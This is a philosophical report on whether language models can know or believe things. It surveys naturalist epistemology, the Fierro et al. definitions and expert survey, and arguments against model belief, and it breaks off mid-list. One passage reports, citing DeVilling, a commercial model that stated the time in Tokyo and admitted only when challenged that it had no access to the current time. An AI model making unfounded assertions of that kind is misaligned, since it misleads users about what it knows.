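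*A Naturalistic Epistemology*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of Kornblith's papers, objects that researchers who look for knowledge will find too many candidates. A plover has true beliefs, reliably produced true beliefs, and reliably produced true beliefs that help it survive. All three are real, and we can't tell by observation alone which of them is knowledge. Kornblith would choose the one that explains most, but explanations differ between sciences. Stephens's approach in *Cognitive Epistemology* is close to Kornblith's but adds cognitive psychology and evolutionary systems theory to the ethology. People also use language to reason in ways that plovers presumably cannot, so even people's unreflective knowledge may differ in kind from a bird's.

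### Information and states of mind

Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) defines knowledge without mentioning justification. Dretske thought that justification-based accounts required too much thinking and so denied knowledge to children and animals that plainly have it. In the book, someone knows that p if the information that p causes or sustains their belief that p. A signal carries the information that p if the probability that p is 1 given the signal and lower without it. A ringing doorbell carries the information that someone is at the door if nothing else could make it ring. If squirrels sometimes set it off, the ringing doesn't carry that information, and a person who hears it doesn't know that there is a visitor, even when there is one.

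On Dretske's account, science could detect knowledge. Whether a signal carries information depends on how it is connected to its source, and people can investigate that connection without taking a position on justification. For example, an engineer can test a doorbell's wiring, and a psychologist can test whether the sound causes the belief that someone is at the door.

On Dretske's account, the model that answers "Canberra" because of a false rule about national universities doesn't know the capital. Its belief comes from the information that a university is in Canberra, not the information that Canberra is the capital. A model that learned from text about the capital is a harder case. The facts about Australia influenced what people wrote, the text changed the model's weights, and the weights affect the answer. But some people write that Sydney is the capital, so a text that names Canberra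 may not make the probability that Canberra is the capital 1. Dretske allowed us to hold certain background conditions fixed when we calculate this probability, and a defender could count the general accuracy of reference books among them. Under those conditions, the model may well know. If we instead count every careless website as a possible source, the model doesn't know, and hardly anyone who learned the capital by reading does either.

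Timothy Williamson argues in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that knowing is itself a state of mind, like believing and wanting, and that no set of conditions added to belief will define it. If he is right, a science of mind can study knowing because it is one of the states that explain what people do.

Williamson's example is a burglar who spends all night ransacking a house. We might explain this by saying he knew there was a diamond in it. Suppose instead that he had only a true belief that the house contained a diamond, because someone had told him it was under the bed when it was actually in a drawer. He would have looked under the bed, found nothing and probably gone home. Knowledge explains his persistence better than true belief does. An opponent can answer that the burglar has different beliefs in the two cases, since he relies on the story about the bed in only one of them, and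 that a full list of his beliefs would explain everything. Williamson would reply that we rarely have such a list, and that "he knew" captures what many persistent searchers have in common.

A researcher could try something similar with a model by giving it misleading reasons to doubt that Canberra is Australia's capital. A model that kept its answer would resemble the burglar who keeps looking. However, a model that believed the capital was Sydney might keep its answer just as firmly without knowing the capital. And if Australia moved its capital tonight, a model cut off from the news would no longer know what the capital is, although none of its weights had changed. So even if knowing is a state of mind, activations alone would not show whether a model knows something.

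### Paul's classification

In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul grant language models "instrumental knowledge", which they define by a set of abilities. They contrast it with the "worldly" knowledge that people ordinarily have, and they ask how far a language model's abilities involve a world model, which is an internal representation of how things are arranged and affect one another. A thinker can use a world model to work out what would happen in new situations. For example, someone with a good mental map of Australia can say whether a tourist in Sydney is in the capital, even if they have never considered the question before. Yildirim and Paul think language models could acquire worldly knowledge by degrees, depending on how much of a world model is worth having for their tasks.

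This could explain the pattern in our imaginary results. A model could learn to answer direct questions about the capital without representing where anything is. It would then do well on the 20 rewordings and worse on the follow-up questions. But it is unclear how far instrumental knowledge supports saying that a model knows Canberra is the capital, because knowledge that consists in abilities sounds more like knowing how to do something than knowing that something is true.

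L. A. Paul took up the subject again in January 2026, starting from a definition of knowledge as information that a system possesses and can use to guide its actions. Her classification runs from worms to people, and she constructs a separate concept of knowledge for language models. Her starting definition is less demanding than Kornblith's or Dretske's. It doesn't mention justification or require belief in any strong sense, which is presumably how worms can qualify. Researchers can also test for knowledge defined this way, by checking whether a system contains some information and whether its behaviour depends on it. A high probe score is evidence only that the system contains the information.

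A separate concept of knowledge for language models lets us describe what they can do without first deciding whether they belong with animals. But "knows" would then mean something different in "the model knows that p" than in "the dog knows that p". Evidence that a model has knowledge in the new sense would not show that it has the kind we attribute to the dog, and readers may not notice the difference because the word is the same.

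In *LLMs Don't Know Anything* (2024), a reply to the earlier paper, Mariel Goddu, Alva Noë and Evan Thompson argue that knowledge requires a living body engaged with a world. They say that people who credit models with knowledge mistake tools for agents and infer an understanding of causes from an ability to predict. The warning about prediction is useful, because a model can predict the word "Canberra" from patterns in text without representing anything about cities. Whether it is a mistake to call models agents depends on what an agent is. Models that plan and carry out long tasks are agents in the sense that matters to software engineers, but they have no body to keep alive.

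### Whether training can replace evolution and perception

Perception and evolution both tie an animal's beliefs to the facts. Perception connects beliefs to what is happening around the animal now, and evolution has shaped how the animal forms them. BJPS Review of Books' *Hilary Kornblith, Scientific Epistemology*, a review of a later Kornblith book, illustrates the role of evolution with a marine iguana. You see one for the first time, and it sneezes salty mucus onto your leg. You conclude that marine iguanas do this and keep your distance from the next one. Yet someone who sees Barack Obama on a first visit to Heathrow Airport doesn't expect to see him there every time. Kornblith explains the difference by saying that our minds, like our eyes, have true assumptions about the world built into them. One of these is presumably that animals of the same species are alike.

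Training could similarly give a language model a tendency to generalise in ways that suit the world its training text describes. A model trained on text about many countries could learn to treat each as having a capital, usually just one, that stays the same from one sentence to the next.

But pretraining rewards predicting text, whether or not the text is true, so a model can learn popular mistakes along with facts. Posttraining can correct some of these mistakes, though only when the people who rank the answers can tell which ones are true.

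Evolution, like training, doesn't reward truth directly. A plover that treats every moving shadow as a fox will have many false beliefs but may still raise more young than one that waits to be sure. Quine took some encouragement from Darwin, remarking that creatures whose generalisations are always wrong tend to die before they reproduce. But as Kornblith points out in *What Is Naturalistic Epistemology?*, psychology could replace the theory of knowledge on these grounds only if the ways we form beliefs perfectly matched the ways we ought to form them. Natural selection supports at most a rough match, so philosophers would still have to say where the two differ. Likewise, we can't infer that a model's answer is reliable just because training produced it, but we also can't conclude that training is the wrong kind of process to produce knowledge just because it doesn't reward truth directly.

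Perception is harder to replace. A plover can look back to see whether the fox is following, while a model with fixed weights and no other source of information can't check facts about Australia. This doesn't rule out knowledge, since most people also learned about Canberra from others and have never checked. But it means the model's knowledge of facts that can change goes out of date. A model that can search the web can use what it finds to correct its answer, much as the plover adjusts its behavior after looking back.

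### Whether a kind found in animals includes machines

Read literally, Kornblith's definition excludes language models, because they have no biological needs and natural selection did not preserve their traits. We could replace needs with tasks, and natural selection with the choices of developers, who keep only the versions of a model that answer well. Models would then know things when they have reliably produced true beliefs that explain their success. The reliability of a model's belief-forming process depends partly on how we describe that process, and the same difficulty arises with people and animals.

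Models may fit the revised definition and still not belong to the kind. Kornblith arrived at the original definition by studying animals, and he thinks we discover what a kind is instead of stipulating it. Biologists discovered, for example, that whales have more in common with cows than with cod, even though whales live in the sea and have fins. Researchers would likewise have to find out whether what is true of animals that know things is also true of models. An animal that knows where its nest is can typically use this information for many purposes, such as returning to the nest, defending it and leading a fox away from it. Our imaginary model gives weaker answers to follow-up questions, so it may not use its information as flexibly. If that pattern were common, it would be a reason to put models in a different kind, though the reason would weaken if the pattern became rarer as models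 improved.

Someone who thinks knowledge is a biological kind can object that flexible use is only a symptom, and that the animal cases belong together because true belief helps keep animals alive. Someone who studies control systems might reply that accurate information can serve purposes other than survival. Both similarities are real, and the choice between them depends on what we want the category to explain. An evolutionary biologist may have good reason to exclude machines, while a researcher who wants to predict when a system will act successfully may have equally good reason to include them.

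## The middle view: philosophy sets the standard and experiment tests it

Alvin Goldman, an American philosopher, thought that epistemologists need psychology but that psychology alone can't tell them what justification is. He called this position moderate naturalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it holds that epistemology needs help from science, especially the science of the mind. It also holds that whether a belief is justified depends on the psychological "(perhaps computational)" processes that produce or preserve it, which could include processes in machines.

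### Goldman's two stages

In *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), Goldman divides the work between philosophers and psychologists. Philosophers begin by reflecting on cases to find out what makes a belief justified. For example, two people might expect a dry Saturday, one because she has read the forecast and the other because she has planned a picnic and can't bear the thought of rain. Most of us would say that only the first is justified, even if Saturday turns out dry. On Goldman's account, this is because reading forecasts mostly leads to true beliefs and wishful thinking doesn't. Psychologists then find out which processes people use to form beliefs and how often each leads to the truth. If they discovered that vivid memories are often wrong, the standard would stay the same, but fewer of our memories would meet it.

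Suppose a researcher applies this standard to our imaginary model by asking it for 100 national capitals, and it gets 98 right. Ten of the countries have a capital that isn't their largest city, and both mistakes are among those ten. The process that produced the answer "Canberra" is then right 98% of the time if we describe it as answering questions about capitals, but only 80% of the time if we describe it as answering questions about capitals that aren't the largest city. Philosophers call the problem of choosing between such descriptions the generality problem. Goldman (2017), in *What Can Psychology Do for Epistemology?*, lists it among four topics on which current psychology might help. Psychologists might show, for example, which descriptions pick out processes that occur in the mind. With a model, researchers could trace the computations behind "Canberra" and see which other answers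 depend on them, but they would still have to decide whether 80% is reliable enough.

Goldman later came to think that reflection is itself a simple kind of experiment. A philosopher who considers the picnic case and notices a reluctance to say "justified" has learned something about their own concept of justification. Neta argues in *Two Legacies of Goldman's Epistemology* that Goldman influenced philosophers in two opposing ways. His account of justification led some philosophers to doubt that anyone can discover by reflection alone what supports what, while his defence of intuitions encouraged philosophers to rely on their intuitive responses to imaginary cases. A moderate naturalist could reply that those responses are evidence about our concepts, and that we need observation to learn which processes are reliable. That reply seems right to me only if knowing our concepts is enough to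 set the standard, which Goldman's critics deny.

### What thinkers can do, and what justification depends on

Some naturalists think psychology also limits the standard itself, because "ought" implies "can". The philosopher Richard Grandy argues that we shouldn't fault people for failing to follow strategies that their minds can't carry out. The argument runs:

1. People ought to form beliefs in a certain way only if they are able to.
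2. Psychology shows what people are able to do.
3. So psychology can show that a proposed standard asks too much.

A rule might require all of a person's beliefs to be consistent with one another. The textbook way to check is to write out every combination of true and false for the simple statements involved. For 100 independent statements, there are 2^100 combinations, or more than 10^30. A computer that checked a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years. Shortcuts exist for many cases, but nobody checks all their beliefs, so everyone would fail a standard that required it.

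The principle works better for blame than for knowledge. We don't blame a prisoner in a windowless cell for being unable to find out whether it is raining, but the prisoner still doesn't know. The same is true of a model that doesn't know a country has moved its capital because it has no access to the news. It is also unclear whose abilities should set the standard. One that suits human memory may be too lenient for a system that can check a thousand consequences of a claim in a minute.

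Moderate naturalists can also say that justification depends on natural facts without being definable in terms of them. Philosophers call this supervenience. Two paintings with the same pigments in the same places can't differ in beauty, even though nobody can define beauty as an arrangement of pigments. Likewise, two believers who are alike in every natural respect, including their histories and surroundings, can't differ in whether their beliefs are justified. Kim accepts this, although he criticizes Quine. He thinks a justified belief must have some feature, describable in factual terms, that makes it justified.

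Many opponents of naturalism accept it too. Feldman and Conee, in *Internalism Defended*, hold that justification supervenes on the believer's mental states. Unlike many traditional philosophers, Goldman also wants to explain why a belief is justified. For example, one principle is that anyone who has a sensation of red, and believes they are having one, is justified in that belief. Goldman says this may be correct but doesn't tell us why the belief is justified. He thinks the reliability of the process that produced the belief would explain it.

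Which facts researchers need depends on which view is right. If Feldman and Conee are right, and if models have mental states at all, then those states alone determine whether a model's belief is justified. If Goldman is right, researchers also need to know how often the process that produced the belief yields truths, which they can't learn from the model's state at one moment. Supervenience implies that some set of natural facts determines whether the belief is justified, but it doesn't specify which set.

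### Haack's modest naturalism

Susan Haack, a British philosopher, gives psychology a smaller role than Goldman does. In an interview with Chen (2003), in *The Intellectual Journey of an Eminent Logician-Philosopher*, she says that Quine ran together three ideas:

- epistemology depends partly on assumptions about human beings and their cognitive powers;
- the sciences of cognition should answer the questions of epistemology;
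- those questions are illegitimate, and scientific questions about learning should take their place.

Haack accepts only the claim that epistemology depends on assumptions about people. She argues that no science can explain what makes evidence better or worse, or why a true prediction supports a theory, yet science would make no sense if these were bad questions.

*Quine on the Nature of Naturalism* describes Haack's reading of Quine, on which he sometimes uses "science" for the natural sciences and sometimes for everything we believe from experience, including history and common sense. She thinks this leads him from the reasonable claim that epistemology belongs to our empirical beliefs in general to the claim that it belongs to psychology, which doesn't follow. Haack also thinks that natural science can't be used to justify itself, just as a sacred text can't prove its own truth by claiming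 to be true. She judges science by the standards of evidence we use in everyday life, and finds that it has met them rather well. The paper defends Quine, arguing that he and Haack talked past each other because they had different ideas of what a traditional question about knowledge is.

Haack compares evidence to a crossword. How reasonable an entry is depends on the clue and on how well the entry fits with those that cross it. The clues stand for a person's experience, and the completed entries for the person's other reasons. A language model that has learned only from text seems to have plenty of crossing entries. Its claims about Canberra, the Australian parliament and the Australian Capital Territory may support one another. Its wrong answer about the tourist in Sydney is an entry that doesn't fit. Whether the model has any clues is less clear. Its training text might count as a kind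 of experience, or it might be more like entries copied from other people's crosswords.

Haack's standards presuppose human senses and limits. Anyone who applies them to a model must therefore argue either that the model has something that functions as senses do, or that the difference doesn't matter.

### Whether reflection only records philosophers' opinions

The middle view relies on reflection to find the right standard. Bishop and Trout (2005), in *The Pathologies of Standard Analytic Epistemology*, argue that reflection reveals only what philosophers happen to think. Philosophers test a theory of knowledge by looking for cases it seems to get wrong, and they reject or revise the theory when they find one. The most famous such case is Gettier's story about Smith and the ten coins. Physicists would never have accepted relativity if they had rejected every theory that conflicted with their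 considered judgements about time. Bishop and Trout conclude that the method describes how a small group of people, mostly well-off Westerners with doctorates in philosophy, judge beliefs, but doesn't show how anyone ought to judge them.

They support this with a 2001 study by Weinberg, Nichols and Stich. Participants read about Bob, who thinks his friend Jill drives an American car because she has driven a Buick for years. Thieves have recently stolen the Buick, and Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. A large majority of Western participants said Bob only believes Jill drives an American car, while most East Asian and Indian participants said he really knows it.

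According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several later studies failed to reproduce those differences. In 2015 Stich himself co-wrote a paper arguing that some intuitions about knowledge are stable across cultures. But agreement doesn't fully answer Bishop and Trout, because people everywhere could make the same mistake. Bishop and Trout draw a comparison with everyday physics. Many people, including students who have taken physics courses, think that a tossed coin keeps rising because an upward force is still pushing it, but ignoring air resistance, the only force on the coin is gravity.

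Defenders of reflection can reply that knowledge differs from forces. A coin's motion doesn't depend on our concepts, but whether Bob knows something depends partly on what "know" means, and competent speakers are a good source on that. Bishop and Trout answer that describing a concept accurately is worthwhile only if the concept belongs to a successful theory. They also see no evidence that philosophers have special expertise in reasoning.

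They would start instead from what they call ameliorative psychology, research that recommends better ways to reason. Their best-known example is a rule that Lewis Goldberg published in 1965 for diagnosing psychiatric patients from a personality questionnaire. It adds three of a patient's scores, subtracts two others and calls the patient neurotic if the result is below 45 and psychotic otherwise. On 861 patients the rule was right 70% of the time. The accuracy of the 29 clinicians Goldberg compared with it ranged from 55% to 67%.

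This is a good reason to use the rule, but it doesn't remove the need for reflection. The percentages count both kinds of error equally. Someone has to decide whether mistaking a psychotic patient for a neurotic one does more harm than the opposite mistake. If it does, the share of right answers is the wrong measure. Bishop and Trout think practical results provide a check, since good reasoning tends to lead to success. That may work for medical diagnosis, but it works less well for knowledge, because a person who guesses that Canberra is the capital of Australia will address letters to its government as correctly as someone who knows.

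Puddifoot (2012), in *Psychology and the Goals of Epistemology*, proposes a way to set the standard without treating intuitions as decisive. She rejects both Goldman's combination of armchair analysis with science and Kornblith's claim that knowledge is a natural kind. She asks what people achieve by classifying beliefs as knowledge, and she accepts an account of knowledge only if it helps them achieve it. One such goal might be to identify the people, or the models, whose answers we can trust without checking. We could then judge a standard by how well it serves that goal. However, a doctor and a quiz player need different things from a model, so their standards may differ.

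### A measurement and a bridge principle

However philosophers arrive at a standard, a researcher who wants to apply it to a model needs an argument of this form:

1. **Measured facts:** p is true, and the model meets condition C with respect to p.
2. **Bridge principle:** any system that meets condition C with respect to a true proposition knows that proposition.
3. **Conclusion:** the model knows that p.

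The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them, and it helps to find out which.

Suppose one researcher's bridge principle requires a model to correctly answer at least 95% of all possible rewordings of a question. A colleague's principle requires it to get at least 90% of the consequences right. The imaginary model got 19 of 20 rewordings and 7 of 10 follow-up questions right, so the researcher says it knows Canberra is the capital, and the colleague says it doesn't. Because they agree on every measurement, they can't settle their disagreement by repeating the tests and have to argue about what knowledge requires.

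The researcher might also be wrong about the measured facts. The principle covers all rewordings, but the test used only 20. If those were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 75% to nearly 100%, so 19 right answers don't show that the rate is at least 95%. The interval for the follow-up questions is even wider, from about 35% to 93%. Asking more questions would help with this kind of error.

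Some disputes involve both premises. For example, to infer belief from the probe score of 0.93, we need a principle about internal states, perhaps that the model must use the information they contain. We then need an experiment to test whether it does.

The bridge principle also determines what the conclusion means, so a model that counts as knowing under a lenient principle may not know in the sense a reader has in mind.

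### Five definitions and a platypus

Fierro and colleagues wrote bridge principles for five definitions of knowledge. They count a model as believing p if it assigns p high confidence compared with the alternatives, such as Sydney or Melbourne when p is that Canberra is Australia's capital. They also define a stricter kind of belief, which this report calls coherent belief, where the model also believes everything that follows from p and nothing that implies p is false.

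| Definition | What the model must satisfy | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | p is true, and the model coherently believes it | Measure confidence in p, in what follows from p and in statements that conflict with p |
| Justified true belief | p is true, the model believes it, and the model or its inference is "partially interpretable" | Trace the belief to training text that clearly states p, or check the reasoning that leads to p |
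| Knowledge bank | p is in the model's store of known propositions | None that they recommend |
| Intellectual virtue | p is true, and the model believes it only because of a concern for truth | Trace the belief to reliable text, and show that the model can tell reliable text from unreliable text |
| Correct prediction | The model probably has true-belief knowledge of p and of the relevant propositions that follow from it | Sample the relevant consequences and set a threshold, for example 95% |

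Fierro and colleagues illustrated the differences with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and the proposition that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. If platypuses lay eggs and mammals don't, platypuses aren't mammals. The model therefore failed the true-belief test, because its beliefs together imply that the proposition is false.

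The model passed the test for justified true belief. When the researchers asked for a step-by-step explanation, it listed the features of mammals, compared them with those of platypuses and concluded that platypuses are mammals that lay eggs. It also passed the prediction test, since "mammals don't lay eggs" is true of nearly all mammals, so it rarely leads to error. The researchers gave no verdict on the other two definitions. The model dates from 2024, so its mistakes are weak evidence of how current models would answer. The example still shows that the same answers can count as knowledge under some definitions and not under others.

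Someone could question the measured facts, because "mammals don't lay eggs" may be a loose generalisation, like "birds fly", which people accept while knowing about penguins. The model's step-by-step explanation suggests this reading, since it describes live birth as true of most other mammals. But when the researchers asked what a mammal is, the model listed live birth as a key characteristic. They could have asked whether any mammals lay eggs. A "yes" would have suggested that the model had not contradicted itself.

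Another critic could question the bridge principles. The definition of coherent belief is too strict if read literally. Every truth of logic follows from every proposition, so a model that coherently believed platypuses are mammals would have to believe every truth of logic, which no person does. Fierro and colleagues recommend testing a large sample of consequences, which makes the test practical but leaves the definition just as strict. The prediction definition avoids some of this problem by counting only relevant consequences, but relevance depends on the task. The three follow-up questions that our imaginary model got wrong might matter to a tourist but not to someone checking an address.

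The test for justification may be too easy to pass. An explanation that a model gives on request is not necessarily the reason for its answer, just as a juror who votes to convict because he dislikes the defendant's tattoos can still cite the evidence. In the platypus explanation, the model also made the doubtful claim that a platypus's hair is not very visible, although platypuses have dense fur. The phrase "partially interpretable" is also a problem if it means that researchers can trace how the model reached its answer, because a better tracing tool could then make an unjustified belief justified without any change in the model.

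### Whether the definitions match their philosophers

Fierro and colleagues attribute each definition to a philosopher, and two of the attributions are misleading. They attribute justified true belief to Robert Nozick, but his well-known 1981 account doesn't require justification. On this account, a person knows p if p is true, they believe it, they wouldn't believe it if it were false, and they would still believe it if it were true in slightly different circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among those who explain knowledge by how belief depends on the facts.

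On Nozick's account, the test is whether the model would have answered differently if Australia had a different capital. A model that learned from accurate reference works probably would have, because the reference works would have been different. A model that relied on the location of the national university might still have said "Canberra". The test doesn't require either model to explain its answer. Nozick also denied that knowing something requires knowing everything that follows from it, so he would not have accepted full coherence as a requirement.

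Fierro and colleagues attribute the knowledge-bank definition to Timothy Williamson, whom they describe as a relativist about truth. Williamson does think that knowledge can't be defined in terms of belief, but he also holds that nobody can know something false. The formal version of the definition drops that requirement, so a model with "Sydney is the capital of Australia" in its bank would count as knowing it, though Williamson would say that it doesn't. Researchers can still use the five definitions regardless of who first proposed them, but a model that passes one of the tests has not necessarily met the standard of the philosopher whose name is attached to it.

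### What philosophers and computer scientists think

The survey by Fierro and colleagues shows how much experts agree on a bridge principle. Of the 105 respondents, about 53 considered themselves philosophers and 38 computer scientists. The respondents read an invented story in which a scientist proves that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, then rated five statements about what it takes to know this, from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). The table counts ratings of 1 or 2 as disagreement and 4 or 5 as agreement.

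| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge bank | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Correct prediction | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

Virtue was the most popular definition among philosophers, and computer scientists liked it as much as justified true belief. It is also one of the hardest to test, because nobody has settled what it means for a model to aim at the truth. Most experiments at the time came closer to testing true belief or correct prediction, definitions that most of the philosophers did not endorse. A philosopher and an engineer could therefore disagree about whether the same result concerns knowledge.

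The wording may have influenced some of these answers. The statement about prediction used the word "useful", and Fierro and colleagues suspect that some respondents took the statement to mean that all knowledge must serve a practical purpose. The statement about true belief left out the coherence requirement. The knowledge-bank definition differs from Williamson's view, so the 84% who disagreed with the definition were not necessarily disagreeing with him.

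The survey also asked whether language models know anything now and whether they could in principle.

| | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Models know now | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
| Models could know in principle | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

The other respondents were undecided, found the question unclear or gave another answer. In both groups, fewer people said no when asked whether a language model could know anything in principle, so some of the scepticism was about the models of the time. But a third of the philosophers thought that no language model could ever know anything. Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists denied that anything non-human can know. The respondents were also divided on whether knowledge should be defined differently for non-humans. Among philosophers, 33% thought it should and 30% thought it should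 not, compared with 44% and 34% of computer scientists.

These numbers are small, and the 11% of philosophers who said that models know things amounts to about six people. The researchers recruited through mailing lists and personal contacts, so people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. Even a large and representative survey would show only what experts believe and how they use the word "know". That would help predict how readers will understand a claim about what a model knows. It can also show that a researcher's definition is unusual, but not that it is wrong, for the reason Bishop and Trout give.

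*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of describing models in human terms, returns to the dispute between Yildirim and Paul and their critics. It reports the worry that phrases such as "the system knows X" encourage people to think of the system as human.

Some of that disagreement is about belief. All of the five definitions except the knowledge-bank definition require belief for knowledge. A philosopher who thinks that models have no beliefs can accept any of the other four, accept every measurement of a model's output, and still conclude that the model knows nothing.

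## The views that models have no beliefs, or plainly have them

Some researchers think language models have no beliefs, so no experiment could show that a model knows Canberra is the capital of Australia. Others think that anyone who has asked a chatbot a question has already seen that models have beliefs. People on either side can accept a probe score of 0.93 without changing their minds.

### Learning from text alone

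In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system can't learn what words mean from text alone. They reasoned that meaning connects words with things outside language, such as cities, and a text-only model never encounters those things in training. Someone who tried to learn Hungarian from a dictionary written entirely in Hungarian would have a similar problem, because every definition would consist of more Hungarian words.

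Bender and Koller imagine two people on separate islands who talk by telegraph while a highly intelligent octopus listens in. The octopus has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages well enough to imitate one of the people. Then one person invents a catapult and tells the other about it. Nothing like it has appeared in the messages before, so the octopus can't understand what it is or predict how it works. If a language model is in the same position, it doesn't understand the word "Canberra", and it is hard to see how it could believe anything about the city.

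One reply relies on the philosopher Saul Kripke's idea that a chain of use connects a name with a thing. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, describe a man called Luke who reads a false sentence about the mathematician Peano. Reading it is enough for Luke to use the name to refer to Peano. Similarly, a model gets the word "Canberra" from people whose use of it goes back to the city. This doesn't directly contradict Bender and Koller, who were mainly asking what a model can learn. The word could refer to Canberra even if the model didn't grasp what it refers to.

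Kripke also required speakers to intend to use a name the same way as the people they learned it from, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Millière and Buckner describe two responses to this problem. Koch argues that developers build models to continue people's use of words, and that this substitutes for the intention. Pepp drops the requirement, partly because people sometimes refer to things involuntarily.

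In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) consider a much simpler program that chooses each word by looking at which words followed the same preceding words in its source text. If it looks back a thousand words, it just copies passages, and the copies mean what the originals meant. Similarly, a photocopy of an atlas page still means that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but the photocopier doesn't believe this. So even if we can use causal accounts to determine which proposition a model's output expresses, they don't show that the model believes it.

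Models can also invent names, such as a name for part of a picture they have drawn with keyboard characters. No chain of earlier use connects the new name to that part, so the name seems to require an intention on the model's part. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a model has such intentions if attributing them to it best explains its behaviour. This is a much stronger claim than they need for copied words.

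Experiments can check Bender and Koller's prediction that a system trained only on text would fail a sensitive enough test. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes a 2022 study by Patel and Pavlick of GPT-3, which had learned only from text. They gave the model grids of zeros containing a single 1 and asked which direction the 1 was in. After seeing examples of only north and east, it could also label south and west, even in rotated grids, where the words no longer had their usual directions. This is some evidence that it had learned how directions relate to one another. But the grids were also text, so a sceptic can say that the model only connected text with more text.

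Goldstein and Levinstein also think a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists did about things too small to see. They don't claim to know whether it could represent the catapult.

Many current models learn from images as well as text, and some control robots, so the argument that models learn only from text no longer applies to them. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, answer that images and sounds are only more binary data. But the eye also converts light into nerve signals, so they need to explain why those signals can carry meaning if numbers from a camera can't.

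### Playing a part

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a chatbot as "role-play all the way down". They think no real voice lies behind the character it plays, so it makes little sense to say that the chatbot literally has beliefs. The software puts hidden text before the user's question to introduce a conversation with a helpful assistant, and the model continues that conversation in a plausible way. If the user asks for the capital of France, the model answers "Paris" because that is what such an assistant would say.

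Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model whose training ended before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022. It gives France, the 2018 winners, as the champions. A person who gave this answer would probably have an outdated belief. They argue that the model is playing a character who believes what a knowledgeable person would have believed in 2018.

Shanahan and colleagues also describe a game of 20 questions in which the chatbot has to think of an object. The user asks yes-or-no questions and then gives up, and the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, so it evidently had not chosen one beforehand. They think that a chatbot similarly never settles on a single character.

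If a chatbot named the same object every time, that would be evidence against this. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot could do so by writing the object down in a note hidden from the user. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning could include such a note if the software kept it for later turns. Shanahan and colleagues might still say that only the character had made a choice.

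A steady answer about Canberra wouldn't refute them either. They expect a chatbot to give much the same answer each time if it is playing an honest character, and varied answers if it is making things up. Generating the answer many times can therefore distinguish these two cases, but it can't distinguish a chatbot playing an honest character from one that believes what it says.

Playing a part doesn't rule out belief. An actor who plays a geography teacher can say that Canberra is the capital of Australia and also believe it. A chatbot may differ from the actor because everything it says is part of some role, whereas the actor's belief also shows offstage. However, Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models. They say it is unclear how well the argument applies after further training, when the distinction between the model and its characters may start to break down. The chatbots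 people use have all had such training, so this uncertainty applies to them. Experiments with truth probes bear on whether a role changes what a model internally treats as true.

### No belief, so no knowledge

Krzanowski and Lipińska conclude that models know nothing, partly because the traditional definition of knowledge requires belief. They hold that belief is a mental state found only in humans and some animals, and that saying a machine knows something is a category mistake, like asking what the number seven weighs. They suggest calling what models produce "knowledgeS", for simulated knowledge. They acknowledge that reliabilism could allow machines to know things, but they don't pursue that possibility.

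Krzanowski and Lipińska define believing something as taking it to be true, and they say that attributing belief to machines would require redefining the word. If so, no result could count against them, even though whether a model takes something to be true sounds like a question researchers could investigate. Someone who uses "belief" more broadly would also have no reason to accept their conclusion.

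DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, also denies that models have beliefs, but evaluates their outputs as claims to knowledge. The output "Your package will arrive on Tuesday" is an assertion, and we can ask what supports it. If the model has no access to tracking data, the assertion is unjustified even if it turns out to be true. DeVilling describes a commercial model from 2024 that gave the time in Tokyo as 3:47 p.m. and stated only when challenged that it had no access to the current time.

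This approach is useful because we can often find out what information a system had when it answered. For example, we could judge the answer "Canberra" by asking whether the model's sources support it and whether it expresses the right amount of confidence. But we would be judging only the claim, as we could with a claim in a printed timetable, so the result wouldn't tell us whether the model knows anything.

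### Beliefs as explanations of behaviour

Interpretationists think that to have beliefs is to behave in ways that beliefs and desires explain well. The best-known are the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. Suppose you leave your queen unguarded against a chess program. By assuming that the program wants to win and can see that the queen is unguarded, you can predict that it will take the queen without knowing anything about its code. By contrast, we can explain why a stone falls without saying that it wants to reach the ground.

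On this view, interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together. Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker's definition, on which believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if that belief and your other beliefs were true. For example, a model that wants to help a user write to the Australian government, and believes that Canberra is the capital, should tell the user to send the letter there. A model that said "Canberra" in a quiz but sent the letter to Sydney would be harder to interpret. If such conflicts were common enough, beliefs and desires would no longer explain the model's behaviour, and an interpretationist would have to conclude that it had neither.

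A sceptic can reply that attributing beliefs to a model is only a useful fiction. Interpretationists answer that people have beliefs in the same sense, and that no further fact makes their beliefs real. The philosopher Ned Block challenged this kind of view by imagining a machine that converses intelligently but looks up every reply in a gigantic table. If this machine has no beliefs, then whether a system has beliefs depends on its internal workings as well as its behaviour. Language models are not such tables, since they produce text that was not in their training data, but the example still counts against interpretationism as a general theory.

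Goldstein and Levinstein consider both behaviour and internal states. They survey five conditions that philosophers have set for representing the world:

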